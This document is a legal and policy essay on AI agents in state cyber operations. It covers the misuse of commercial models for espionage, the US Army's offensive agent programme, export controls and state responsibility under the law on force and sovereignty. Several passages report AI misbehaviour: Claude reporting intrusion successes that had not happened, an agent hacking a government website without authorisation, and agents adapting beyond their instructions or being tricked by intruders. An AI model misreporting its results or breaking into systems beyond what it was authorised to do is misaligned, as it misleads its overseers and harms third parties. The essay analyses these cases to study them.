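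A different group, whose Chinese-speaking members probably live in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from an agency in Southeast Asia. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule and collected open-source material, such as American military documents, that matched the interests of a state intelligence service. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no agency behind it, so contractors, trainees or ambitious freelancers may have carried it out. China would be legally responsible in only some of those cases.

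Google's security researchers have followed the same development through misuse of the company's Gemini models and investigations at hacked firms. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that attackers had moved from using AI for productivity to deploying malware that queries a model while it runs. *When AI Agents Attack* (2026), a study by Raluca Csernatoni and Patryk Pawlak for the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes an early example. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, targeted Ukrainians with a data-stealing program that queried an openly available model hosted by an American company.

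By May 2026 the same Google team was describing agents in live operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese actor used two agentic hacking tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool recorded its findings about the target and used them to choose which scanner to run next. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Hackers linked to Russia added harmless code written by a model to malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations, to disguise what the malware did.

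Google also reports that attackers use models most often for research and troubleshooting, as other customers do. The more striking cases involve agents that carry out whole stages of an intrusion. Anthropic reports that AI carried out or coordinated the operation in most of its 2026 cyber cases, while people still set the targets and reviewed the results. No operator in the state-linked cases described here sent an agent to destroy equipment or disable a service.

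### What the accusers called it

Anthropic called the 2025 campaign "espionage" and a "cyberattack", but it did not use either word as a term of international law or cite a rule that China had broken. It told the affected organisations and the authorities but did not publish the victims' names, so outsiders do not know which governments might have a complaint. Its term "state-sponsored" is also looser than the legal test for attribution, because a government could fund and protect a group without directing or controlling it. Google's reports use similar phrases, such as a "nexus" with a country.

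Lawyers and military specialists were already discussing the subject when Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November 2025, the second day of a workshop held by the Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy. Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that participants disagreed. Some held that AI changes the degree of cyber operations but not their kind, because the possible effects stay the same, and that existing law is generally sufficient. Others thought the scale and frequency of such operations might soon exceed what states can cope with, and wanted lawyers to revisit their conclusions as the technology changes. The workshop dealt mostly with warfare and did not decide whether the campaign was lawful.

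Under their published positions, France could have called a break-in at one of its ministries a breach of sovereignty in itself, whereas Britain would normally have found no breach without coercion. AI did not create this disagreement, which does not depend on how much of the work the model did.

### American plans

The United States has been more open than most about wanting AI in its cyber operations. On 6 March 2026 the White House released a seven-page national cyber strategy with six pillars. Under the pillar on shaping adversaries' behaviour, the administration says it will "deploy the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations" (quoted in Skadden, *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, 2026). Csernatoni and Pawlak write that the strategy promotes agentic AI for both defending networks and disrupting opponents. The Congressional Research Service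 notes in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) that each of the six pillars resembles earlier government policy.

The White House also rejected "partial measures and ambiguous strategies" in the document, according to Washington Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026). That phrase referred to earlier administrations' hesitation. A government can commit clearly to striking back without saying which foreign operations it regards as a use of force.

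The strategy offers private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). In August the White House went further and authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets. Tucker (2026), in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*, compares this with privateering, the old practice of licensing private ships to attack an enemy's trade. Csernatoni and Pawlak worry that contractors could become early users of offensive agents and blur the line between state and private action. The line is most likely to blur where the arrangement is informal. A firm that attacks a server on the government's instructions legally acts for the government, and a written authorisation would make that easier to prove.

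The most detailed evidence on offensive agents concerns the US Army. Army Cyber Command, which conducts the service's hacking and network defence, has sent possible contractors documents about a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the programme is mainly offensive and that its agents are to navigate networks on their own, identify targets and "neutralize" them. The Army told contractors who asked that neutralising could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily" or deleting it from the target. The legal consequences of these actions could differ widely. Deleting hostile malware might breach nothing more than sovereignty, and on the British view not even that, whereas permanently disabling a system that a country depends on could be a use of force. The programme is at an early stage, and Biddle notes that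 soldiers at computers have so far done most of this work.

The Army is moving faster on defence, at least in public. Its Project Griffin is meant to take in data from the service's network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). An Army official quoted there feared that vulnerable agents would give adversaries a way in. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October a task force had sketched an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. Commanders still decide which risks a machine may handle, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in October that the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI,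 as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. The Pentagon was by then preparing its own cyber strategy, and the officials who previewed it in September stressed offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*.

### Who gets the strongest models

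Restricting access to the most capable models has become a separate means of control. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, access went first to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before others had the same capability. In June, Anthropic added 150 more organisations in fifteen countries.

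The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview, which solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish. But it struggled against a hardened network with defenders actively responding, which is closer to what an attacker would face at a foreign defence ministry.

By the time Csernatoni and Pawlak published in early July 2026, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so the order in effect disabled the models for everyone. The block on the Fable line did not last. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested Fable 5.2, a successor that Anthropic had released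 to the public.

Earlier in the year, the US government had instead sought looser limits. In February the secretary of defence threatened to end Anthropic's $200 million contract unless the company allowed unrestricted military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI received a military contract within hours. Neither of Anthropic's conditions dealt with hacking, so the episode does not show how a company would respond to a demand for offensive cyber agents.

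Company policy, procurement and export control have thus determined who may use these models, and the distinction between force and lesser wrongs has played no visible part. The controls also have limited reach. In the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, hackers used its smaller, generally available models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The Russian and Chinese-speaking groups did not need the restricted models for their espionage.

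### Does ambiguity make hostile operations cheaper?

People who write about the gray zone often assume that unclear law encourages states to use it. Unclear law could lead to more operations by reducing the penalties for hostile acts short of force or by helping attackers deny them. It could also give victims an excuse not to escalate, which would limit the consequences of these operations, or make law-abiding governments hold back, which would reduce their number.

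One argument is that legal ambiguity and AI agents together should lead governments to order more cyber theft. A state that steals files can expect protests, sanctions and perhaps expelled diplomats, but no lawful military response. If the victim cannot be sure that the theft was unlawful, it will also hesitate to take countermeasures. Agents reduce the need for skilled labour, the other main constraint. Governments can also keep ordering these operations, because thefts do not add up to an armed attack in the way that repeated damage might.

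The best-known test of how states behave in practice uses the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a record of cyber operations between pairs of rival states compiled from public sources. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) found that only 20 of 126 active pairs of rivals had used cyber operations against each other from 2001 to 2011, and that those operations were limited in number and severity. Using a later version of the data, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen (2019) counted 272 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016 in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*. Only 11 of them, or 4%, won even a temporary political concession. Physical destruction like that at Natanz is so uncommon that writers on the subject return to the same few cases.

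This pattern only partly fits the argument that unclear law encourages cyber operations by letting states carry them out with few consequences. States do stay far below the threshold of armed attack. But if unclear law had removed nearly all the consequences, more than 20 pairs of rivals should have tried cyber operations in a decade, even allowing for undetected ones. States would also cluster below a clear threshold if they all feared crossing it, and an unclear one might lead careful governments to stay further away.

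Espionage also fits the argument poorly. States risk little by spying, mainly because they have never agreed to ban it, and most of them prefer it that way. They know it is permitted, or at least tolerated, and clearer thresholds for the use of force would not change that. The 2025 campaign would probably have gone ahead even if every government had published a position as detailed as Norway's.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is a broader source for this kind of work. It covers politically relevant incidents since 2000, including those by non-state groups, and researchers at Heidelberg University and partner institutions code their technical, political and legal features. Like the dyadic data, it depends on what becomes public. Isolating the effect of ambiguity would require comparing similar operations under clearer and less clear rules, for instance operations against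 a state before and after it published a position. The counts described here do not include that comparison.

### Cover for denial

A government can deny a cyber operation by disputing either the technical or the legal attribution, but unclear law helps it dispute only the legal attribution. UNICRI (2026), the UN's institute for research on crime and justice, concludes that countermeasures become difficult without a clear trace of the state itself, and that this creates a permissive environment.

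Agents strengthen this cover in some respects. A skilled operation used to suggest a well-funded service, but Anthropic finds that sophistication no longer indicates who is responsible, because individuals with a model can do what once took a team. Operators who run their agents on stolen credentials also leave records that point to the credentials' owner. According to Google, the Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to help develop software that probably manages a network of relay devices for hiding where intrusions come from. The workshop participants expected AI-enabled operations to become harder for victims to detect.

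Yet the 2025 campaign was exposed because it used a commercial agent. The attackers sent their instructions to a company in another country that could read them, whereas a group that writes its own malware and runs it from its own servers leaves traces mainly on the victim's systems. Anthropic mapped the campaign in ten days and then publicly accused China. A government that cared above all about deniability would run an open model on its own machines, where neither Anthropic nor Google would see its requests.

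*The illogic of plausible deniability* (Canfil, 2022) questions whether states still benefit from hiding behind proxies in cyberspace. Western governments now accuse Russia and China by name quite often, on evidence that would not always satisfy a court. They risk little by doing so if they respond only with criticism or sanctions that do not legally require a prior wrong. States need legal attribution to justify countermeasures or self-defence, but victims seldom claim either, so doubts about attribution have seldom been tested.

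### A way out for the victim

Ambiguity can also serve the state that has been attacked. A government that publicly calls an operation an armed attack will face pressure to retaliate. If the operation's legal status is unclear, the government can protest, repair the damage and avoid a war that neither side wants. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) documents older examples from government archives. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. The US government knew but kept quiet, partly because publicity would have increased demands to widen the war.

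States targeted by cyber operations seem to behave similarly. They have avoided calling non-destructive operations a use of force, and governments have seldom invoked the Tallinn rules. Their silence could reflect a deliberate choice to keep things calm, but it could equally come from weak evidence, embarrassment, a wish to protect intelligence sources, or an intention to carry out similar operations themselves.

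Experiments help separate some of these motives. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) surveyed Americans about scenarios in which their country was attacked by cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were considerably more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after the other attacks, even when the effects were comparable, so their reluctance cannot be explained by cyberattacks usually doing less damage.

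Legal ambiguity is unlikely to explain this result. Members of the public probably didn't have Article 51 in mind, and under a test based on scale and effects the law would treat equal harm equally. If anything, respondents held back where a lawyer would have found a clear right to respond. Presidents and ministers may reason differently from respondents because they have classified evidence, advisers and allies to consider.

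AI agents could make this restraint harder. A victim can more easily stay silent about one intrusion than about fifty in the same week, and the companies that run the models may publish the case even if the victim objects. A government that has promised consequences for every attacker also finds it harder to ignore an attack. These are inferences, because none of the evidence on victims' restraint comes from operations that agents conducted.

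### Caution

Where the rules are unclear, a government that fears breaking them may do less than the law allows. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) explains that the US Defense Department requires a legal review before it acquires cyber weapons. But according to the department's own manual, not every cyber capability is a weapon. Uncertainty about whether a tool is a weapon may therefore let it avoid a review that uncertainty about the law would have made stricter.

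War games give some evidence of restraint in using cyber weapons, but they don't show that law is the cause. *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons in a Crisis* (Schneider, 2018) reviewed six strategic games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to begin a cyberattack, and said they feared escalation. Six games is a small sample, and the players knew that nobody would be hurt.

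In a larger series of wargames, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023) had 580 players manage a crisis between nuclear-armed states. They varied whether a team could hack the opponent's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable to hacking. Uncertainty about their own vulnerability did not push players to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their hacking tools too much and planned more aggressive strikes on the opponent's nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, vulnerable teams also leaned towards delegating launch authority in advance or automating it.

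The games predate AI agents and involved technical rather than legal uncertainty, so they do not show how leaders respond to unsettled law. They do suggest that false reports from agents could be dangerous in a crisis. In 2025, Claude reported successes that had not happened, and the operators caught the errors because they had time to check. A commander falsely told during a crisis that a hostile missile network had been disabled might become wrongly confident.

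Outside the games, it is hard to find a government that has visibly held back its AI agents because of the law. The Army's offensive programme has gone ahead despite the existing legal disagreements. European governments rely more on regulation, resilience and legal restraint, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak, but they also have less offensive capability and depend on American models. Outsiders cannot tell whether a state that does not attack lacks the means or has scruples.

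### Technical limits and missing cases

States may show restraint simply because destructive cyber operations are hard to carry out. Lennart Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that speed, intensity and control work against each other. An attacker who wants a large effect needs months of preparation, and one who hurries risks early discovery or damage in the wrong place. Using interviews, leaked documents and forensic evidence, he examined the five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine and found that these trade-offs had limited the strategic value of all five. If he is right, the datasets contain few destructive incidents more because of technical difficulty than because of law.

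Agents affect the parts of this trade-off differently. They clearly help with speed. The 2025 campaign took days to do work that Csernatoni and Pawlak estimate would have taken skilled people months. Agents may also help with intensity as models get better at finding flaws. They are weakest on control, because they make false reports and it is hard to predict what they will do in an unfamiliar network. A state that wants to steal documents can tolerate poor control, because a mistake usually loses it only its access. Poor control is much more dangerous in an operation against a power grid, where the same mistake could push the damage past the threshold the state meant to stay below.

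Secrecy limits every count of these operations. Anthropic can see how Claude is used, and Google can see how Gemini is used and what happened in the client intrusions it investigates. A military service with its own models would appear in neither company's logs. Government agencies have the strongest reasons to use private systems for sabotage, because they hide it more carefully than routine spying. The absence of destructive state agents from the published cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

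The older studies do not cover AI agents, so we cannot assume that the patterns they found will continue, but they do suggest competing predictions. If destructive operations have been rare because they are technically difficult, they should become more common as capable agents spread, even though the law has not changed. If they have been rare because states fear escalation, they should stay rare while espionage multiplies, as it has in the cases published so far. Neither outcome would by itself show that legal ambiguity has an effect. That would require evidence that states under clearer rules behave differently from states under vague ones, and with only 37 published positions, most of them recent, there is little variation to study.

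## Is unintended harm by a state's AI agent a breach of international law?

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025, people picked the victims and approved the break-ins, so their employer could hardly have called the intrusions accidental. An agent with more freedom may do something that nobody ordered, and whether its state has then broken international law depends on which rule applies. A state can breach another's sovereignty without meaning to, but it probably cannot commit a prohibited intervention by accident. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on force covers unintended harm, although recent government statements tend to support holding a state responsible for harm it should have expected.

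Suppose state A's cyber agency runs an AI agent to defend the country's ministries. The agent detects an intruder, traces the connection to a server in state B, enters the network there and shuts that network down. The network belongs to a hospital, whose computers the intruder had hijacked to hide its tracks. One patient dies in intensive care because the alarms stop working. Another dies in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. The agency wanted the agent to stop the intrusion and did not know a hospital was involved.

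International law treats the agent as a tool of the agency, and the agency is an organ of state A, so the shutdown is state A's conduct. A private company's agent raises a separate problem. The remaining question is whether state A's conduct broke a rule.

### No general rule on fault

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles contain no general rule on whether a state must be at fault, because the Commission left the matter to each individual obligation. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, so a state cannot commit it by mistake. Lawyers call responsibility subjective when a breach requires intent or negligence, and objective when it requires neither.

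Haataja argues that a state can use force by accident because Article 2(4) specifies no mental element, and that even a programming error is therefore no excuse. But Schmitt (2020) points out in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and the international law of sovereignty and intervention* that a rule can require intent without mentioning it. Many specialists think Article 2(4) is such a rule.

### Must a state intend to use force?

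The fullest treatment is by Russell Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, most writers on the subject hold that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it uses force intentionally, though few have examined what that means. He separates three versions of the requirement, which give different answers when an operation goes wrong:

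| What the breach requires | Force aimed at state B hits the wrong target in B | Force aimed at B hits state C | An operation not meant to be forcible causes destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent: to use force against that target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent: to use force against that state | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| General intent: to use force at all | Breach | Breach | No breach |
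| Objective responsibility: no intent | Breach | Breach | Breach, if the state caused the harm |

The hospital case belongs in the last column. The agency meant to disconnect an intruder, which is not normally force, so state A did not breach the ban on the use of force under any of the three versions of intent. It might have done so if the agency had known that the AI agent was virtually certain to cause such harm, because lawyers can treat near-certain knowledge as a form of intent.

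Most of the few who have looked closely think a breach of Article 2(4) requires hostile intent. They begin with its forerunner, the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". War in that sense presupposes a hostile purpose. Buchan replies that the Charter's drafters chose a wider prohibition. They banned "force", including force used in any manner inconsistent with the UN's purposes, so the Pact is a poor guide to Article 2(4).

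Another argument that force requires intent relies on the rule against intervention, which requires coercion. Christian Henderson, a specialist on the use of force, finds "unintentional coercion" close to a contradiction in terms. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice described force as a particularly obvious case of coercion, so force might seem to be a kind of intervention and to need intent as well. Buchan accepts that the two rules were once joined but argues that they have since separated, so that the rule against intervention now forbids coercion and the rule against force forbids violence. The hospital case supports him, because two people died even though nobody forced state B to decide anything.

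Supporters of a hostile intent requirement also point out that Article 2(4) bans threats of force in the same sentence, and that a threat requires intent. Buchan answers that the two bans need not have the same content just because they share a sentence. That seems right, since a threat communicates a purpose and is hard to make by accident, while accidental destruction is common.

The main state practice cited for the view that the ban on force covers only intentional attacks is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft hit the embassy because its crew was working from outdated maps. Several Chinese nationals died. China accused the United States of violating its sovereignty and the conventions on diplomatic relations but did not expressly allege a breach of the ban on force. Some commentators infer that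 China saw no such breach because the United States had not meant to attack China.

Buchan reads the Security Council debate differently. China said that the United States had "attacked" its embassy and had broken international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said that the bombing violated the UN Charter. The record is too limited to support either conclusion. A breach of sovereignty does not require intent either, so China's words are as consistent with the sovereignty complaint it actually made as with an unstated charge of unlawful force. Russia already regarded NATO's whole campaign as a breach of the Charter.

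### Negligence as a middle position

A state might instead be responsible only for force that it used carelessly. The Belgrade bombing would count as careless, because American officials revised the map in 1997 and 1998 without noticing that the embassy had moved in 1996. Two governments have made similar arguments before the International Court of Justice. When Cameroon accused Nigeria of sending troops into the disputed Bakassi Peninsula, Nigeria pleaded an "honest belief" that the land was Nigerian or, failing that, a "reasonable mistake". After the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down in 1988, Iran argued that the act was deliberate, but that it would have been just as unlawful if it had resulted from gross negligence. The Court ruled on neither argument. It decided who owned Bakassi and thought it unnecessary to go further, and Iran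 and the United States settled out of court.

Buchan argues that a use of force can be unlawful without intent or negligence. His best evidence is the series of national positions on cyber operations, none of which requires either. The American statement of 2012 comes closest, listing intent among several factors to weigh. Australia and New Zealand look to the effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union to those that were "expected". The other documents' silence about intent proves little, because their drafters may not have been thinking about accidents. The Australian and New Zealand wording is stronger evidence, because "or reasonably expected" would be redundant if a state had to intend the effects.

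Buchan also argues that if Article 2(4) required intent or negligence, a state might avoid responsibility when its warship's AI-enabled air defences shot down the wrong country's aircraft, or when a system built for passive defence malfunctioned and attacked computers abroad. The victim would also have to prove what a foreign government had in mind. Ian Brownlie, an authority on the use of force, called a state's aggressive purpose "something of a chimera", and it is even harder to find when software took the decisive step.

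Objective responsibility also has a drawback, because under the single American threshold a malfunction could give the victim grounds to consider a military reply. The victim would still have to show that force was necessary, which would be hard once the other government had switched off the agent and explained what had happened. Buchan expects that governments may prefer to settle genuine mistakes through diplomacy. On balance his argument is stronger, though more because of the gaps an intent requirement would leave than because of any clear precedent.

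### Linking the state to the deaths

Without some limit, objective responsibility would make a state answer for every consequence of its operation, however remote. Buchan argues that causation provides the limit. Article 2(4) doesn't mention causation, but because its ban on force depends on effects, he reasons that a state breaches it only if it caused those effects. He takes his tests for causation mainly from compensation disputes, in which tribunals decide which losses a wrongful act caused. He applies them by analogy, since the Commission has said that the necessary causal link can vary from one obligation to another.

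Causation has a factual part and a legal part. International tribunals usually settle the factual part by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the state's conduct. The hospital would have kept running if the agency had not deployed its agent, so state A is a factual cause of both deaths. The intruder is also a factual cause, because the agent would not have entered the hospital's network if the intruder had not hidden there. The test allows several causes, provided that each was necessary.

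The "but for" test fails to identify a cause when each of two causes would have been enough by itself. If an allied state's agent had been chasing the same intruder and had sent its own shutdown command at the same moment, State A could say that the hospital would have failed anyway, and so could its ally. Under the test, neither state would have caused the outage, and no state would be responsible for the deaths of two patients. Buchan accepts this result.

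To solve this problem, legal theorists have proposed treating conduct as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. State A's command and the hospital's dependence on the network were together sufficient for the outage, but the dependence alone was not. State A therefore counts as a cause, and so does its ally by the same reasoning. Buchan finds little sign that international courts or governments have adopted this test, so a state that relied on it would be asking a tribunal to take a new approach.

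Legal causation then asks whether the harm is too remote from the conduct for the state to answer for it. Governments have used several wordings, and they matter most for the second patient, who died in the ambulance:

| Wording | Who uses it | Would the death in the ambulance count? |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Norway, as one indicator of force | Probably not, because other events came between |
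| "Proximately result in" | United States, in 2012 and 2021 | Open to argument |
| "Results in" or "leads to" | Austria, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia | Unclear, since the words set no limit on the length of the chain |
| "Reasonably expected" or "expected" | Australia, New Zealand, African Union | Yes, if a reasonable state would have expected the outage and the delay |

The directness test is simple to apply, and the International Court of Justice used a version of it when it considered compensation for the Bosnian genocide. But the test leaves out knock-on effects, which are much of the harm cyber operations cause. A proximity test covers more but is vaguer, because nobody has explained where a proximate cause ends and a remote one begins. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 uses both ideas, treating directness as a factor in identifying force and "reasonably foreseeable" effects as the measure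 of an armed attack.

Buchan prefers a test of reasonable expectation. Under this test, a state is responsible for harm that a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen when it launched the operation, whatever the officials involved actually had in mind. A government can apply the test when deciding whether to go ahead, and a court can apply it afterwards. Critics object that almost anything is foreseeable, so liability would be unlimited, but Buchan thinks the objective standard limits it. On his account, a state is responsible for the damage if its surveillance drone crashes in a forecast storm, but not if freak weather brings the drone down on a day with a good forecast.

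Buchan argues that this differs from negligence, because precautions are no defence if the harm was still foreseeable. In his example, which resembles Stuxnet, a state plants an AI capability in a nuclear plant's isolated network and takes reasonable steps to keep it there, but a technician unwittingly carries it out and it does damage in other countries. Buchan would hold the state responsible despite its care, because viruses are known to escape.

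The same reasoning applies if the intruder deceived the agent, choosing the hospital because it expected the agent to attack whatever machine the intruder was hiding behind. If state A should have known that somebody could trick the agent in this way, the trick does not relieve it of responsibility. If it had tested the agent thoroughly, and the agent had resisted such tricks before, Buchan would treat the trick as a new and independent cause. If the intruder was working for a third state, that state could be responsible too, since any reasonable government in its position would have foreseen the result.

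### Sovereignty without intent

Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international lawyer, raised the same problem for sovereignty in October 2026, after several incidents in which companies' agents had broken into outside systems. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, published on EJIL: Talk!, she asks what follows if a model that a state uses for its own defence mounts an operation against another state without its operators' knowledge. Following the Tallinn Manual, she says a state can violate another state's sovereignty either by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions.

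The Tallinn experts had already agreed that an operation can violate sovereignty even if nobody intended the consequences that make it a violation. Schmitt applies this to a state that uses software to map a foreign network, seeking only information, and unexpectedly damages the system. Most lawyers regard mere espionage as lawful, but in his view this state has breached sovereignty. His reason, which is directly relevant to AI agents, is that the less control a state has over an operation, the more sensible it is for the state, rather than the victim, to bear the risk of mistakes.

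The two deaths make the hospital case a clear violation for governments that treat sovereignty as a rule. If nobody had died, the answer would depend on what happened to the machines. Schmitt counts permanent loss of function and damage that requires new components as violations, but states have not agreed on whether temporary outages count. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, reported in July 2026 that the African Union shares France's view that unauthorised access is itself a violation. On that view, state A broke the law as soon as its agent entered the hospital's network. State A would have broken no rule on any of these views if its agent had stayed inside the ministries' own systems and blocked the intruder's traffic.

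The second basis could matter more than it first appears. A hospital outage does not usually interfere with an inherently governmental function, because hospitals need not be run by a state, though disrupting a government's pandemic response might. But law enforcement is such a function. If state A's police had run the agent to collect evidence against the intruder, then by Schmitt's reasoning they would have usurped state B's authority merely by doing police work there without its consent, even if the agent caused no damage.

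The law is unsettled on whether a reasonable mistake could excuse state A. Schmitt considers a lawful countermeasure against one state that spills over into another, and concludes that even an honest mistake should not excuse the spillover. Reparation is due only for a wrongful act, so an excuse would leave the innocent state to bear the loss from another state's error. Lawyers tend to be more forgiving when a state wrongly believes that it is under armed attack.

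Schmitt goes further than Buchan in one respect, leaving open the possibility that a state can breach a rule with no intent requirement even if the consequences were unforeseeable. A failure that no reasonable agency could have expected might then violate state B's sovereignty without being a use of force. This distinction makes sense, because an accusation of force carries graver consequences than a duty to repair the damage.

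State A's more promising defence is the plea of necessity, which Schmitt expects to make accidental spillover less likely to be unlawful. The plea would be hard to use here because it fails if state A could have blocked the connection instead, or if the shutdown seriously impaired an essential interest of state B. A working hospital is probably such an interest.

### Accidental coercion

The answer is the opposite under the rule of non-intervention. Schmitt imagines a state that uses autonomous software to steal vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and stop work to check their data, which delays the vaccine. The theft has disrupted a matter that states may decide freely, but the state behind it never wanted to influence the victim's policy. Prohibited intervention requires coercion, and coercion implies a purpose, so Schmitt finds no prohibited intervention.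 State A did not commit one at the hospital either, because it wanted nothing from state B.

Haataja explains that the relevant intent is the state's purpose in using the software, even if the state did not expect the particular technical result. If state A sent an agent to disrupt hospitals until state B changed its health policy, and the agent shut down a hospital that was not on its target list, the operation would still be an intervention.

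The intent requirement could loosen if governments defined coercion purely by its effects, because they would find it harder to explain why intent should matter. Most of the Tallinn experts defined coercion as an act "designed" to deprive a state of its freedom of choice, but a minority thought it enough that the act had that effect. Australia's position also refers to effectively depriving a state of its ability to control or decide matters of a sovereign nature. An outage can take control away from a health ministry whether or not anyone planned it. Neither Haataja nor Schmitt, however, concludes that intervention can be accidental.

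### Is everything foreseeable, or nothing?

A test of reasonable expectation suits machines that fail in familiar ways, such as drones in storms. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developers know that it will sometimes do things they cannot predict. A victim can argue that unpredictable behaviour was therefore foreseeable, and that the state must answer for whatever the agent did. This would turn foreseeability into strict liability, which Buchan regards as too broad. The state can argue that it should not answer for any of the harm because nobody could have foreseen the particular act, but accepting this would give states a stronger defence the less predictable their agents were.

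Buchan leans toward the victim's side. If a state deploys a system without adequate training and testing, he treats almost all of the resulting effects as reasonably foreseeable. He also considers software that a state programs only to copy data but that adapts and starts deleting files or shutting down networks to reach its goal. He argues that states should not launch such systems unless they are reasonably confident of how the systems will behave, and that a state that launches one without that confidence should be responsible for any forcible effects. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, took a similar view in March 2026. He argues that well-documented weaknesses of machine learning, such as vulnerability to deliberately corrupted training data, are foreseeable, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain.

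This removes any reward for ignorance, because an agency that skips the tests cannot plead that it knew of no danger when a reasonable agency would have looked. But it also brings back something close to negligence. Buchan would excuse a state whose system had gone through comprehensive testing "in line with prevailing industry standards" and was then fooled in a way that nobody expected. A court deciding that question would examine how careful the state had been, as it would under a negligence rule. The two standards still differ in cases like the escaped virus, where the risk remains obvious after every precaution.

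Many of these disputes depend on how specifically the harm is described. No agency could have predicted that its agent would shut down this hospital on this day. But intruders commonly route their attacks through other people's hijacked computers, so an agent with authority to disable machines abroad will sooner or later come across one that somebody depends on. Described that way, the harm was foreseeable, and state A should answer for it. The case against state A is weaker if the agency had confined the agent to the ministries' own networks, and the agent escaped through an unknown flaw and then reached the hospital by itself.

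The excuse that the harm was unforeseeable is also getting weaker. When Buchan wrote, he understood that systems could not yet use attack capabilities their developers had not given them. Van Benthem's examples from 2026 include an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. The test is what a reasonable state would have foreseen at the time of launch, so each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee. An agency that releases a similar agent in 2027 will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable than one that did so in 2024.

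Governments have not settled how likely the harm must be, and none of the national positions discussed here gives a figure. Buchan asks in one place whether a reasonable state would have foreseen that the effects would occur "in the ordinary course of events", and in another whether it would have foreseen "the potential for force to be used". If tests show the agent attacking an innocent system once in ten thousand runs, a single deployment is unlikely to do harm, so the state would probably be excused under the first wording but not under the second. If the agency runs the agent a million times a year, about a hundred such attacks are likely, and the excuse fails under either wording.

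A state might plead *force majeure* under Article 23 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility. The plea applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to comply, but not if the state assumed the risk of that event. A state would have difficulty showing that it had not assumed the risk if its agency released an AI agent it knew to be unpredictable, with permission to act in foreign networks.

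## Who answers when a company's AI agent breaks into a foreign system?

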